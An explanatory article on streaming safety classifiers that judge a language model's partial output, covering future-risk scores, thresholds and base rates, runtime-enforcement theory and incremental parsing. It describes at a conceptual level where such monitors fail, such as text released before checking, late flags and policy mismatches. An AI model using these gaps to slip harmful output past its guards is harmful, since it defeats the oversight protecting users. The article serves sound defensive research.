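# Judging Harm from Incomplete Text: What Safety Classifiers Can and Cannot Detect from Partial Output

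## What does it mean to judge a text before it is finished?

A safety classifier is a program that reads text going into or coming out of a language model and estimates how likely the text is to break a written policy, such as a ban on instructions for serious crime. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers as a second line of defense, because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them. Some classifiers read the user's request, or prompt, and others read the model's answer. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and many products show each piece to the user almost as soon as it is written. In those products, a classifier that is supposed to stop a harmful answer has to judge it before it is finished.

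### How an answer reaches the user

Language models write in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. At each step the model takes the prompt and every token it has written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. It adds that token to the text and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The prefix is the part of the answer written so far. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each new token as a draw from the distribution P(next token | prompt, prefix). When a classifier judges a prefix, the rest of the answer has not been written yet, and the model could continue the same prefix in different ways.

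In an example from OpenAI's developer guide to streaming, an answer reaches the user's program in twelve pieces, most of them single words. The answer is a harmless joke: "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" When "Because they make up" has arrived, the sentence could still turn into a plain statement about matter.

Developers call this piecemeal delivery streaming, and they use it mainly for speed. Fox (2025), in *The importance of streaming for LLM-powered chat applications*, points out that the first words appear as soon as the model generates them, while a complete answer can take seconds, and that users have come to expect streaming. The drawback is that release, the moment a product shows text to the user, cannot be undone. The product can blank out a paragraph afterwards, but the user may already have read or copied it.

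A developer who wants to check answers can hold each one back until the check is done, check it as it streams, or check it afterwards. Holding back is the default in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, recommends that setting for high-assurance uses and warns that under the faster setting, offending content "may briefly appear" before the guardrails react. Checking afterwards works well for auditing stored conversations, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) notes, but in a live chat the verdict may come after the user has seen the harmful text. Holding back and checking afterwards both rely on a full-response classifier, which judges a response only once it is finished. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a provider that relies on such a classifier either lets harmful text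 leak out before withdrawing it or makes the service slower.

A streaming guard is a classifier that scores a response during generation and can stop it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer must still decide whether to release text before or after it is checked. Cloud services offer both options. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Amazon's service scans one or more chunks (runs of tokens checked or released as one unit) before sending them. In the alternative mode, the service sends chunks immediately until it detects harmful content, then blocks the ones that follow. A sample configuration from NVIDIA also sends text immediately and uses chunks of 200 tokens, so about 200 tokens can appear on the screen before the first check begins. Yu and colleagues chose a compromise. Their system displays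 each sentence only after the guard has cleared it, and the guard checks that sentence while the model writes the next one, so the reader stays about one sentence behind the model.

### Three questions about an unfinished answer

For an incomplete text, "is this harmful?" can mean at least three things:

- Is the prefix already harmful?
- Will the response become harmful?
- Does the whole exchange, prompt and response together, serve a harmful purpose?

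Whether a partial response is already harmful, whether it will probably become harmful, and whether it does become harmful are separate questions. A mild example, slightly extended from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows the difference. A user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password, and the model begins, "Sure! Here is how to get into your neighbor's Wi-Fi:". This prefix is not harmful yet because it contains no instructions. The response will probably become harmful, since openings like this tend to lead to a list of steps. But if the model continues with "knock on the door and ask for the guest password", as it might, the response never becomes harmful.

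Now suppose the user has said earlier that the neighbor is away, that they have the keys, and that they want to use the connection without asking. They ask where routers usually have the default password printed, and the model replies that it is often on a sticker underneath. Every prefix of this reply is harmless, and so is the finished reply, which could come from any router manual. But the exchange still helps someone get onto a network without permission.

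The onset is the point where a text first becomes harmful under the policy applied. Lenin and colleagues describe a response that restates the question, adds a caveat and then sets out a forbidden procedure. The onset is where the procedure starts, even if the response opens with a refusal. Every longer prefix is also harmful because it still contains the offending text. *Kelp* (2025) describes a streaming guard that reads the generating model's internal activations. To reflect this persistence of harm, its training adds a penalty whenever the harm score falls from one token to the next.

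A forecast can go down as well as up. The future-risk score is the probability that a response will turn out harmful, given its prefix and the prompt. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define a score of this kind as an average over possible endings:

future risk = average of judge(prompt, prefix + ending)

Here the judge is another classifier, which gives each completed response a score between 0 and 1. Lenin and colleagues estimated the average score for each prefix by sampling sixteen endings, four from each of four models. If the judge scored twelve endings as 1 and four as 0, the prefix would get 0.75. The result depends on which models write the endings as well as on the prefix. For example, the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. It would carry little risk if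 a very cautious model completed it, but a good deal more if a compliant model did.

Judging a whole exchange requires an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. The prompt alone is not enough. Mishra and colleagues collected 41,944 answers from seven models and had an AI judge decide whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. These verdicts matched the prompts' original dataset labels on only 50.46% of items, barely better than chance. Some of the gap arises because two of the datasets label attempts to override a model's instructions, rather than harmful requests as such, but most of it comes from models giving safe answers to prompts labeled malicious. Mismatches in the other direction seem to be rarer. Li and colleagues' dataset contains 6,091 harmless responses to harmful prompts and 160 harmful responses to harmless ones.

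### What one check covers

The smallest unit a guard can check is a token. Yu and colleagues treat token-by-token checking and whole-response checking as two ends of one scale. For a 500-token response, the guard runs 500 times if it checks every token and once if it checks only the whole response. Frequent checks make it possible to stop a response early, but a single new token adds little meaning. Sentences are more natural units, though they vary in length. Fixed-length chunks are simple to implement but can end in the middle of a thought.

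A single response is part of a conversation, and the conversation belongs to an account. The router example starts to look suspicious at the level of the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* shows developers attaching an end-user identifier to each request, which makes it possible to connect one person's requests across separate conversations.

How often a guard checks a response is separate from its window, the text it processes in each check. Lenin and colleagues' guard produces a score at every token, and its window holds the prompt and the whole response so far. NVIDIA's sample configuration checks every 200 tokens and carries over 50 tokens of earlier text, so a check late in a long answer doesn't cover the beginning.

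### Thresholds, errors and base rates

Classifiers of this kind generally produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold: the system flags anything that scores at or above it. A false alarm is a flag on text that is harmless and would have stayed so. A miss is a harmful text that the classifier never flags. From counts of these errors come the usual measures:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
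- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of all flags that fall on harmful texts.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.

The best classifier that Mishra and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned Llama Guard, had a precision of 0.749 and a recall of 0.876, which gives an F1 of 0.807.

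These figures hold for one threshold. Changing it to flag fewer safe responses means missing more unsafe ones. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) set their streaming guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of safe responses. The guard then caught 83.6% of unsafe responses in a separate test, and 59.5% when they lowered the limit to 1%.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful texts in the data, which was 3.56% in the test set that Mishra and colleagues used. Their fine-tuned Llama Guard scored 0.052 when given only the prompt, which is close to guessing, and 0.885 when also given the response. Accuracy is of little use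 on such data because a classifier that never flags anything would be right more than 96% of the time.

Real traffic is probably more lopsided still. Take a million exchanges of which 1,000 are harmful, and a guard with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

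Of the 5,945 answers that this guard stops, 950 are harmful, so its precision is about 16%. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, the same guard would raise 950 true flags and 5 false ones, for a precision above 99%. A precision or F1 score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to live use. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better, provided that the harmless texts in the test resemble those in the traffic.

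That proviso matters a lot. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, reports an average false-alarm rate of 0.01% on responses to ordinary tasks such as math problems and programming exercises. The largest guard that Kavumba and colleagues trained flagged 4.5% of harmless responses in a test built around requests that merely sound dangerous. The guards and tests differ, so these rates can't be used to rank the guards. In the example above, with 95% recall, precision would be about 90% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and about 2% at a rate of 4.5%.

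### Firing too early and firing too late

A guard that runs many times on one response has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single flag can end the response. Yu and colleagues therefore count a safe response as a false positive if their guard flags it at any prefix. By that measure, the guard's false positive rate was 7.41%. Some guards require two high scores in a row before stopping a response.

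Streaming also adds timing errors. A flag is too late if it comes after the user has seen the harmful text. Ordinary recall still includes late flags as successes, so researchers measure the delay separately. For the guard of Zibakhsh and colleagues, the median delay after the onset of harm was 5 tokens at the 5% false-alarm limit and 8.3 tokens at the 1% limit. The largest guard of Kavumba and colleagues flagged 92.6% of harmful responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. They count a first flag as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence where the harm begins, however early.

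A guard may stop a response before anything harmful has appeared. If the response would have stayed harmless, this is a false alarm. If it would have turned harmful, the early stop is a success for a guard meant to forecast harm, but premature for one meant to detect harm already present. In a test for *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked where harm began in 300 responses, and two existing streaming guards tended to flag the responses before that point. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to keywords setting the guards off. That may be right, but a good forecaster would also flag responses before they turn harmful, so the timing of the flags doesn't show whether keywords were the cause.

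It helps to compare a harmful response with a harmless one that has the same opening. The *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that includes such cases. Its builders labeled responses one sentence at a time to find the first harmful prefix, then took safe openings from those responses and had a model continue them safely. A guard that flags one of these openings will stop the harmless version along with any harmful one.

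## Which kinds of harm can be settled from the beginning of a text?

Some beginnings are ambiguous, like the shared openings just described, but others settle whether the text is harmful. If a response has already printed a customer's password, nothing that follows can make it harmless. Computer scientists studied this difference decades before the first streaming guards, because they needed monitors that could watch a running program and stop it before it broke a rule. Research in their field, runtime enforcement, has established exactly which rules such a monitor can enforce. When a prefix leaves open whether the text is harmful, probability theory still gives a best possible forecast and a limit on its accuracy.

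### Bad prefixes

The basic definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They describe a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs, namely those that obey some rule. For text, the sequence consists of tokens, and the property is the set of responses that a policy allows. (Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use the mirror image and define a policy as the set of outputs it forbids.) A property is a safety property if every violation has a bad prefix, a beginning that no continuation can repair:

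if a response violates the policy, then for some t, its first t tokens followed by any text at all also violate the policy

In the technical sense used here, first-come-first-served is a "safety" property because a server cannot later undo serving someone out of turn. Alpern and Schneider point out that such a violation always happens at an identifiable point, which in a text is the onset.

A rule is a liveness property if every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. Examples are "the program eventually finishes" and "the response tells the user to see a doctor", since a response that hasn't yet done so can still do it in the next sentence. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a policy might let a chatbot quote terrorist propaganda as long as it goes on to criticize the propaganda, but never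 let it print contact details for recruiters. The ban on contact details is a safety property, and the requirement to criticize the propaganda is a liveness property.

Unlike the runs in this theory, chatbot responses have a maximum length. A response that ends without mentioning a doctor has permanently broken the rule. Every rule about finished responses is therefore technically a safety property, because the complete response with its end marker can serve as the bad prefix when no shorter one exists. But a bad prefix that long doesn't help a streaming guard, because the user has already seen the whole text. To be useful in streaming, the bad prefix must be complete before the harmful words are released.

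### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. The monitor has to forbid any prefix that breaks the rule as it stands, even if some continuation would satisfy the rule, because it can't see the future and the program may halt at that point. A model's response may also halt at any point, because the model can reach its length limit, the connection can drop, or the reader can close the window.

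Some safety properties cannot be enforced because the monitor cannot prevent the step that would violate them. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop the program, but it cannot stop time from passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Similarly, a guard that checks text only after release cannot prevent the release of harmful text.

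Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reached a matching result for AI agents that take irreversible actions, such as sending emails or moving money. A gate allows or blocks each action before it happens. It must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy. Ray proved that no gate can do both for a policy that isn't a safety property. Ray also showed that gates can enforce safety properties they are able to recognize, but this result assumes correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?", and in practice only a fallible classifier can answer that question.

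### True, false and inconclusive

A monitor that reports only "violated" or "not violated" doesn't distinguish a rule that is safely satisfied from one that the program may still break. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts for a prefix:

- False, if every continuation violates the rule.
- True, if every continuation satisfies it.
- Inconclusive, if some continuations violate it and others don't.

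One example is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its start-up function. The verdict is inconclusive until either something bad happens, which makes it permanently false, or the program calls the function, which makes it permanently true. A monitor built this way reports a violation at the shortest bad prefix, the earliest point at which the violation is certain.

For most bans on harmful content, a guard can't confirm that a response complies (the verdict "true") until the response ends, because any unfinished response, even a soup recipe, could go on to explain how to make a weapon. The guard can be certain of harm earlier, but if it finds none, it has to keep checking until the end. Rules that require something work the other way round. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a co-safety property as one where every sequence that satisfies the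 rule has a prefix that already guarantees it. For example, if a rule requires the response to tell the user to see a doctor, a guard can confirm compliance as soon as that advice appears, but it can't confirm a violation until the response ends.

Some rules can never get a definite verdict from the beginning of a text. For example, consider the rule "Every request is eventually followed by an answer." After any prefix, an outstanding answer may still come, and a new request may still go unanswered. The rule "Every quotation of propaganda is eventually followed by criticism" has the same form. Fischer (2025) reports in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that 43 of 97 formulas from a well-known collection of software specifications can never get a definite verdict.

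Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* divides the inconclusive verdict on a prefix into "possibly violating" and "possibly conforming". For text, a natural way to choose between them is to ask what the verdict would be if the response stopped there. A hateful quotation that the text hasn't yet criticized is possibly violating, while a paragraph of warnings with no instructions so far is possibly conforming.

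### Sorting harmful texts

The table sorts some common cases by what later text can change. The sorting is based on typical policies, and a case may belong in another row under a different policy.

| The response so far contains | Can later text change the verdict? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A working password or a private address | No | The token that makes it usable |
| Usable instructions for a serious crime | No | The first usable step |
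| A refusal or warning, with no instructions yet | Yes, for the worse | Instructions, or the end of the response |
| A hateful quotation | Yes, if criticism follows | The criticism, or the end of the response |
| A hateful speech that may be fiction or satire | Yes, if the text makes the frame clear | The frame, or the end of the response |
| A dangerous false claim | Yes, if a correction follows | The correction, or the reader acting on the claim |
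| No safety warning where the policy requires one | Yes, by adding it | The warning, or the end of the response |

Whether harm can be settled from the beginning of a text depends mainly on how the text causes harm. Some texts are harmful because they give readers information they can use. A password opens the same account whether it appears in a novel or an email, and a disclaimer doesn't stop a procedure from working. Other texts are harmful because of what they assert or endorse, which depends on context that may come later. A racist speech may turn out to belong to the villain of a story, and an argument for a monstrous policy may turn out to be satire, which a reader may need several paragraphs to notice.

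Some guards treat all harm as the first type. In the system of Lenin and colleagues, once the guard has flagged a response as unsafe, no later text can clear it. This design is right for a bad prefix, but it makes an inconclusive verdict final when a response quotes something harmful and criticizes it two sentences later.

Even a match on a single word can depend on the next letter. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) gives the example of a filter that looks for the whole word "cat". It finds a match when the text so far ends in "cat", but loses it if the next letter is "s". Frost calls such a match provisional. His filter still blocks a chunk when a provisional match completes a forbidden combination, because it applies its rule only to the text so far.

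A harm can also be settled without being easy to recognize. Whether a string of characters is a real password depends on facts outside the text, so a guard may read a bad prefix and be unable to recognize it. Some rules can only be checked by comparing responses. Schneider points out that a ban on leaking information between two variables is not a property in the technical sense, because checking it means comparing different possible runs. A rule against giving worse loan advice to one group of customers is similar. The response to one customer can look reasonable, and the violation appears only when it is compared with the response another customer would have received.

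### When release makes the harm final

When later text could repair a harm, a guard's options depend on whether it has already released the harmful part. Ray illustrates this with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. This isn't possible for a gate that must allow or block each payment immediately. If it allows a payment that is never confirmed, the money is already gone, and if it blocks payments to prevent this, it also blocks ones that would have been confirmed.

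Whether a quotation violates a policy can also depend on the criticism that follows it. A guard that holds back a whole paragraph can release both together, but a guard that releases one sentence at a time has to judge the quotation without the criticism. If it releases the quotation and then ends the response because the quotation looks hateful, the user never sees the criticism. Under a policy that allows quotations only with criticism, the guard has then caused the violation.

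An operator who doesn't want to hold text back can change the rule instead. Banning the quotation outright makes the rule a safety property. Schneider notes that forbidding additional runs never breaks a rule of this type, but also that the extreme case is a policy that allows nothing. A chatbot that can't quote propaganda would be of little use to a history teacher. A milder rule requires the response to identify and criticize the source before quoting it. That rule has the same form as the start-up example of Bauer and colleagues, and any violation is visible as soon as the quotation begins. The guard only has to track whether the criticism has appeared. However, the rule will also stop good essays that put the quotation first.

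False claims fall between the harms that can be settled from the beginning of a text and those that can't. If a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine and corrects it in the next sentence, most readers will probably come to no harm, but someone who copied the number and stopped reading might. Retracting a password or a working procedure in the next sentence doesn't help, because the user already has the information.

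### From verdicts to probabilities

The verdict "inconclusive" applies both to the first line of a soup recipe and to an opening that almost always leads to instructions for a bomb. One way to leave fewer prefixes inconclusive is to ignore continuations that the system would never produce. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a software monitor that does this by giving a definite verdict when every continuation allowed by a model of the system leads to the same result. This helps less with language models, because the standard way of computing their token probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. Since nearly every continuation is possible in principle, it is more useful to estimate how likely the harmful ones are.

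Let H be 1 if the finished response is harmful under the policy and 0 if it isn't. The future-risk score after t tokens is then

V_t = P(H = 1 | prompt, first t tokens)

V_0 is the risk given only the prompt, and the score at the end of the response equals H. A bad prefix has a score of 1 and a prefix with the verdict "true" has a score of 0, whichever model is writing. Inconclusive prefixes can have any score in between.

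For many systems, the probability of a future violation has no clear meaning. Fischer objects that when a monitor doesn't know how a system works, this probability is defined only if we assume someone drew the system at random from a known collection. But a language model gives a probability for every next token, so the probability of a violation is well defined. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of far too many possible endings, so developers estimate it from samples.

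The score has a useful property. Before the next token arrives, the average of its possible new values is equal to its current value:

V_t = sum over all tokens a of P(next token is a | prompt, prefix) × V(prefix + a)

This is the rule for combining conditional probabilities, applied to the next token. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves the same for a patient's estimated risk as test results come in, and explains that after one result has moved the risk, it has no systematic tendency to drift further in the same direction. If a doctor could already expect the next result to raise the risk on average, the current estimate would be too low. This average is over all possible continuations, so the score must still eventually rise to 1 for responses that turn out harmful and fall to 0 for harmless ones.

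### An ambiguous opening, with numbers

Take the opening from the previous section, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and suppose that a model would continue it as a refusal in 50 cases out of 100, as a textbook overview in 30 and as a detailed procedure in 20. Only the procedure breaks the policy, so the score is 0.2. Suppose also that there are three possible next phrases:

| Next words | Refusals | Overviews | Procedures | Total | New score |
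|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a license" | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| "to understand" | 5 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| "the following" | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0.6 |
| All | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 on average |

The new score may be 0, 0.2 or 0.6, but its average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.2, as before.

Now suppose a guard has to decide after the opening whether the response will be harmful. If it flags the response, it is wrong with probability 1 − V_t. If it doesn't, it is wrong with probability V_t. The best it can do is to pick the smaller of the two, so the lowest achievable error, averaged over all prefixes of that length, is

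lowest error = average of min(V_t, 1 − V_t)

After the opening, this is 0.2, and the best decision is never to flag, which misses all 20 procedures. After the next words, the guard should flag only texts that continue with "the following". It then stops 15 procedures and misses 5, but also stops 10 harmless overviews. Total errors fall from 20 to 15, though 10 of them are now false alarms, which never occurred when nothing was flagged.

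The lowest error can never rise as the guard reads more. A guard that has read one more token can always ignore it and decide as it would have before, so its best option is at least as good. This also follows from the graph of min(v, 1 − v), which is a tent with its peak at 0.5, so the average of several points on it never lies above the graph. Because the score is a martingale, the possible new scores average out to the old one, and so the lowest error can't rise. It stays the same if the new token can't change the best decision. In the example, "to understand" leaves the score at 0.2, so it gives the guard no information about whether the text is harmful.

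This also holds when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 5. A guard that judges from the opening alone should flag it, because across 100 responses that gives 80 false alarms and a total of 80, while letting them all through would give a total of 100. A guard that waits for the next words should flag "to understand" and "the following", which gives 30 false alarms, no misses and a total of 30. The calculation assumes that waiting does no harm, which is true only if the guard can hold the text back in the meantime.

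Ray proves a related result about the trade-off between missing harmful actions and blocking harmless ones. At any given miss rate, a gate with more detailed information never has to block more harmless actions than one with less, and no combination of classifiers can beat the limit set by the information they share. Both results assume the best possible use of the text. A trained guard may well do worse on a longer prefix, for example if it saw few long responses in training.

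How much a guard loses by deciding early depends on the information in the remaining text, not simply on its length. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) makes this point about predicting factual errors from partial answers. If the score is exact, the average squared error of a forecast equals the sum of the average squared changes still to come. In the example, the squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after the opening and 0.10 after the next words. The difference, 0.06, is the average squared change in the score when those words arrive. A thousand more tokens of safety advice might add almost nothing to that sum, while one phrase such as "the following" can add a lot.

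### The score depends on the writer and the policy

As the previous section noted, an opening's score depends on the model that completes it. The same opening might score 0.01 with a cautious model and 0.7 with a model that has had little safety training. A guard that weighs false alarms and missed harms equally should let the first model continue and stop the second. Changing the system prompt or sampling settings can also change the score, because it can change how the model completes the text.

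The martingale property fails if a guard judges one model using scores that fit another. Suppose the less cautious model continues with "a license" in 10 cases out of 100, with "to understand" in 20 and with "the following" in 70. A guard that relies on the scores in the table would start at 0.2 and move to an average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.46. A steady drift like this suggests that the scores are wrong for the model in use. The absence of drift is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since a guard that gave every prefix the same score would never drift either. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* also stresses that estimated risks are not exact conditional probabilities, and recommends measuring the difference.

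Kavumba and colleagues found that a guard's performance depends on which model writes the endings it is trained on. On the same test responses, their guard flagged 93.8% of harmful responses on time when trained only on endings written by Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when trained only on endings written by Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama version also flagged somewhat more harmless responses, 5.2% against 4.4%, although that gap is within the variation between training runs. The developer of a guard sold for use with any model has to assume some mixture of models, and the guard's scores will be too high for some customers and too low for others.

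The policy matters just as much, because it defines H. If the policy in the example also banned textbook overviews, the score after the opening would be 0.5 instead of 0.2 for the same model and text. Such policy differences are common in the data used to test guards. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of an earlier version of their guard and attributed 18.1% at least partly to a difference between the benchmark's policy and their own. When the policies differ, a guard can predict the rest of the response perfectly and still give the wrong label.

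## What does incremental parsing show about early interpretation?

A parser is software that works out the structure of a text using a grammar, a set of exact rules for building texts. An incremental parser does this while the text is still arriving, and for many programming languages it can tell with certainty whether an unfinished program can still become valid. Human languages have no grammar that exact, so people and software have to interpret the start of a sentence before they can be sure of it, and sometimes they have to revise that interpretation. Judging whether a chatbot's response is harmful is also less exact than checking a program, because it depends on a policy that people can disagree about how to apply.

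### Viable prefixes

A prefix is viable if some continuation turns it into a valid text. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives three possible verdicts on a string. It can be a member of the language (already valid), a live prefix (not yet valid, but viable) or a dead prefix (not viable). A dead prefix is a bad prefix in the sense of the previous section, with the grammar as the policy. "Member" is a weaker verdict than "true" was in that section, because the next symbol can still make a valid text invalid.

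The same paper uses a small grammar for balanced brackets, in which S stands for any balanced string:

- S → ( S ): a balanced string inside a pair of brackets is balanced.
- S → S S: two balanced strings in a row are balanced.
- S → nothing: the empty string is balanced.

| Text so far | Verdict | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| ( | Live prefix | ( or ) |
| | Member | ( or the end |
| (() | Live prefix | ( or ) |
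|) | Dead prefix | Nothing can repair it |

A parser has the viable-prefix property if it reports an error as soon as it has read a prefix that no continuation can make valid. For example, a parser with this property that checks for balanced parentheses stops at the third symbol of "())()()".

An Earley parser does this by tracking every rule that could still apply. As *Generalized Earley Parser* (2018) explains, the parser keeps a set of partly matched rules at each position, with a dot in each rule marking how far the match has got. After "(", the set contains S → ( · S ), which means that the parser has read the opening bracket and that a balanced string and a closing bracket must follow. Three operations build the next set. Prediction adds the rules that could begin at a dot, scanning moves a dot past the symbol after it if that symbol matches the next input symbol, and completion moves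 the dot past each finished rule in the rules that contain it. After "()", the only symbol directly after a dot is "(". If the next input symbol is ")", scanning finds no match, so the new set is empty and the parser reports an error.

LR parsers, which are common in compilers, also have the viable-prefix property. They follow a single analysis and look up each step in a table. This is fast, but it works only for grammars where the text so far and a fixed number of upcoming symbols determine the next step. An Earley parser also works for ambiguous grammars, because it keeps every possible analysis.

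A parser can detect that a text can no longer be valid, but it can't always identify the writer's mistake. In "())", the writer may have typed one closing bracket too many or forgotten an opening bracket at the start.

Parsers can also work with probabilities. *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities* extends Earley's method to grammars in which each rule has a probability, and calculates the total probability of all sentences that begin with a given prefix. If someone could write grammars of this kind for a chatbot's responses and for the harmful ones among them, the future-risk score would be a simple ratio:

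V_t = P(text begins with the prefix and is harmful) / P(text begins with the prefix)

Nobody has such a grammar for harmful text.

### Constraining code as a model writes it

Constrained decoding uses viable prefixes to keep a language model's output within a grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) describes a version in which the model proposes a token and a program called a completion engine checks whether the text could still become valid with that token added. If it couldn't, the system sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. The system accepts the end marker only when the text is valid.

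An ordinary compiler can't serve as the completion engine because it checks only finished programs. In *GRID*, Arjmandi (2026) shows the problem in a system that writes SQL database queries. No query is one token long, so a checker that accepts only complete queries would reject every possible first token and the model could never start.

Mündler and colleagues check types as well as syntax. A type is a category of value, such as a number or a piece of text. When they let models write TypeScript code without constraints, 94% of the errors that stopped it from compiling were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. In one of their examples, a program has stored a number under the name "num", and the code so far ends with "parseInt(num". The prefix is still viable even though the function parseInt needs text, because adding ".toString()" would convert the number to text. The completion engine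 detects this by searching for chains of operations that lead from a number to text.

Without the type check, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with ", 10)", which is an error, even though the prefix could still have been completed correctly. Constrained decoding doesn't have to predict such an error, because it can reject the faulty token when the model proposes it and let the model choose another, whereas a guard that ends the whole response stops without letting the model try another token.

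The method covers a subset of TypeScript, and in tests it cut compilation errors by more than half. Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and the number of programs that worked as intended rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote new code or translated it from another language.

A grammar can express some safety policies. Arjmandi's system removes from the SQL grammar whatever a user's role doesn't permit, so a model working for someone with read-only access can't produce a command to delete data. But Arjmandi proves that no left-to-right filter based on a context-free grammar (the type of grammar used for the brackets) can enforce limits on which columns of a table a role may read, so the system has to check those limits after the query is complete. This kind of prefix check may therefore be unable to enforce even a policy with an exact definition.

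### Garden-path sentences

Most readers of the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first take the deer to be what the man hunted. On that reading, "ran" has no subject, so when they reach it they have to go back and reinterpret the deer as the one that ran. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning leads readers to the wrong interpretation.

The sentence is grammatical, so a parser with the viable-prefix property would report no error at any point. Given a suitable grammar, an Earley parser would keep both analyses after "the deer" and drop one at "ran". Readers have trouble because they settle on one analysis too soon.

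An initial misreading of a sentence can influence readers even after they have corrected it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object in 33.6% of cases, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the garden-path sentence had prevented the misreading.

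### Measuring revisions

Software that interprets speech or text as it arrives also makes early guesses and revises them. The linguist David Schlangen and several colleagues developed ways to measure this, first for speech recognition. *Assessing and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition for Incremental Systems* (Baumann, Atterer and Schlangen, 2009) gives an example in which a recognizer makes eleven edits, each adding or withdrawing a word, to produce three words. Only three of those edits were necessary. On real recordings, 90.5% of edits were unnecessary.

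Later studies mostly use three measures that Baumann, Buß and Schlangen, in *Evaluation and Optimisation of Incremental Processors*, defined:

- Edit overhead is the share of edits that were unnecessary.
- Correction time is how long the system takes to settle on its final answer for a piece of the input.
- Relative correctness is the share of partial outputs that agree with the system's final output.

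Relative correctness uses the system's own final output as its standard, even when that output is wrong. This distinguishes errors caused by judging early from errors the system would make even with the full text.

In the speech recognition study, a simple rule that delayed changes reduced the share of unnecessary edits from 90% to 10%, but added a lag of 320 milliseconds. According to the study, a system needs a way to determine when a guess is final before it takes an action it can't undo, such as starting to reply to the speaker.

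### Training on incomplete sentences

Speech recognizers are built to take input bit by bit, but many models that interpret text are not. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, reads a whole text at once and interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. In *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) tested how BERT and four smaller models handle partial text, using ten English datasets. Six were for tagging, where the model labels each word, for example as a noun or a verb. The other four were for classification, where it gives the whole text one label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. The researchers revealed each text one word at a time and recorded the model's output after every word.

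They also tried two remedies. In truncated training, they cut off the training sentences at random points, so that the model learned from incomplete text. With delayed output, the model saw one or two more words before giving its first answer. The table shows BERT's results on part-of-speech tagging and on one of the review datasets:

| | Tagging: edit overhead | Tagging: relative correctness | Reviews: edit overhead | Reviews: relative correctness |
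|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Standard training, two-word delay | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Truncated training | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Truncated training, two-word delay | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

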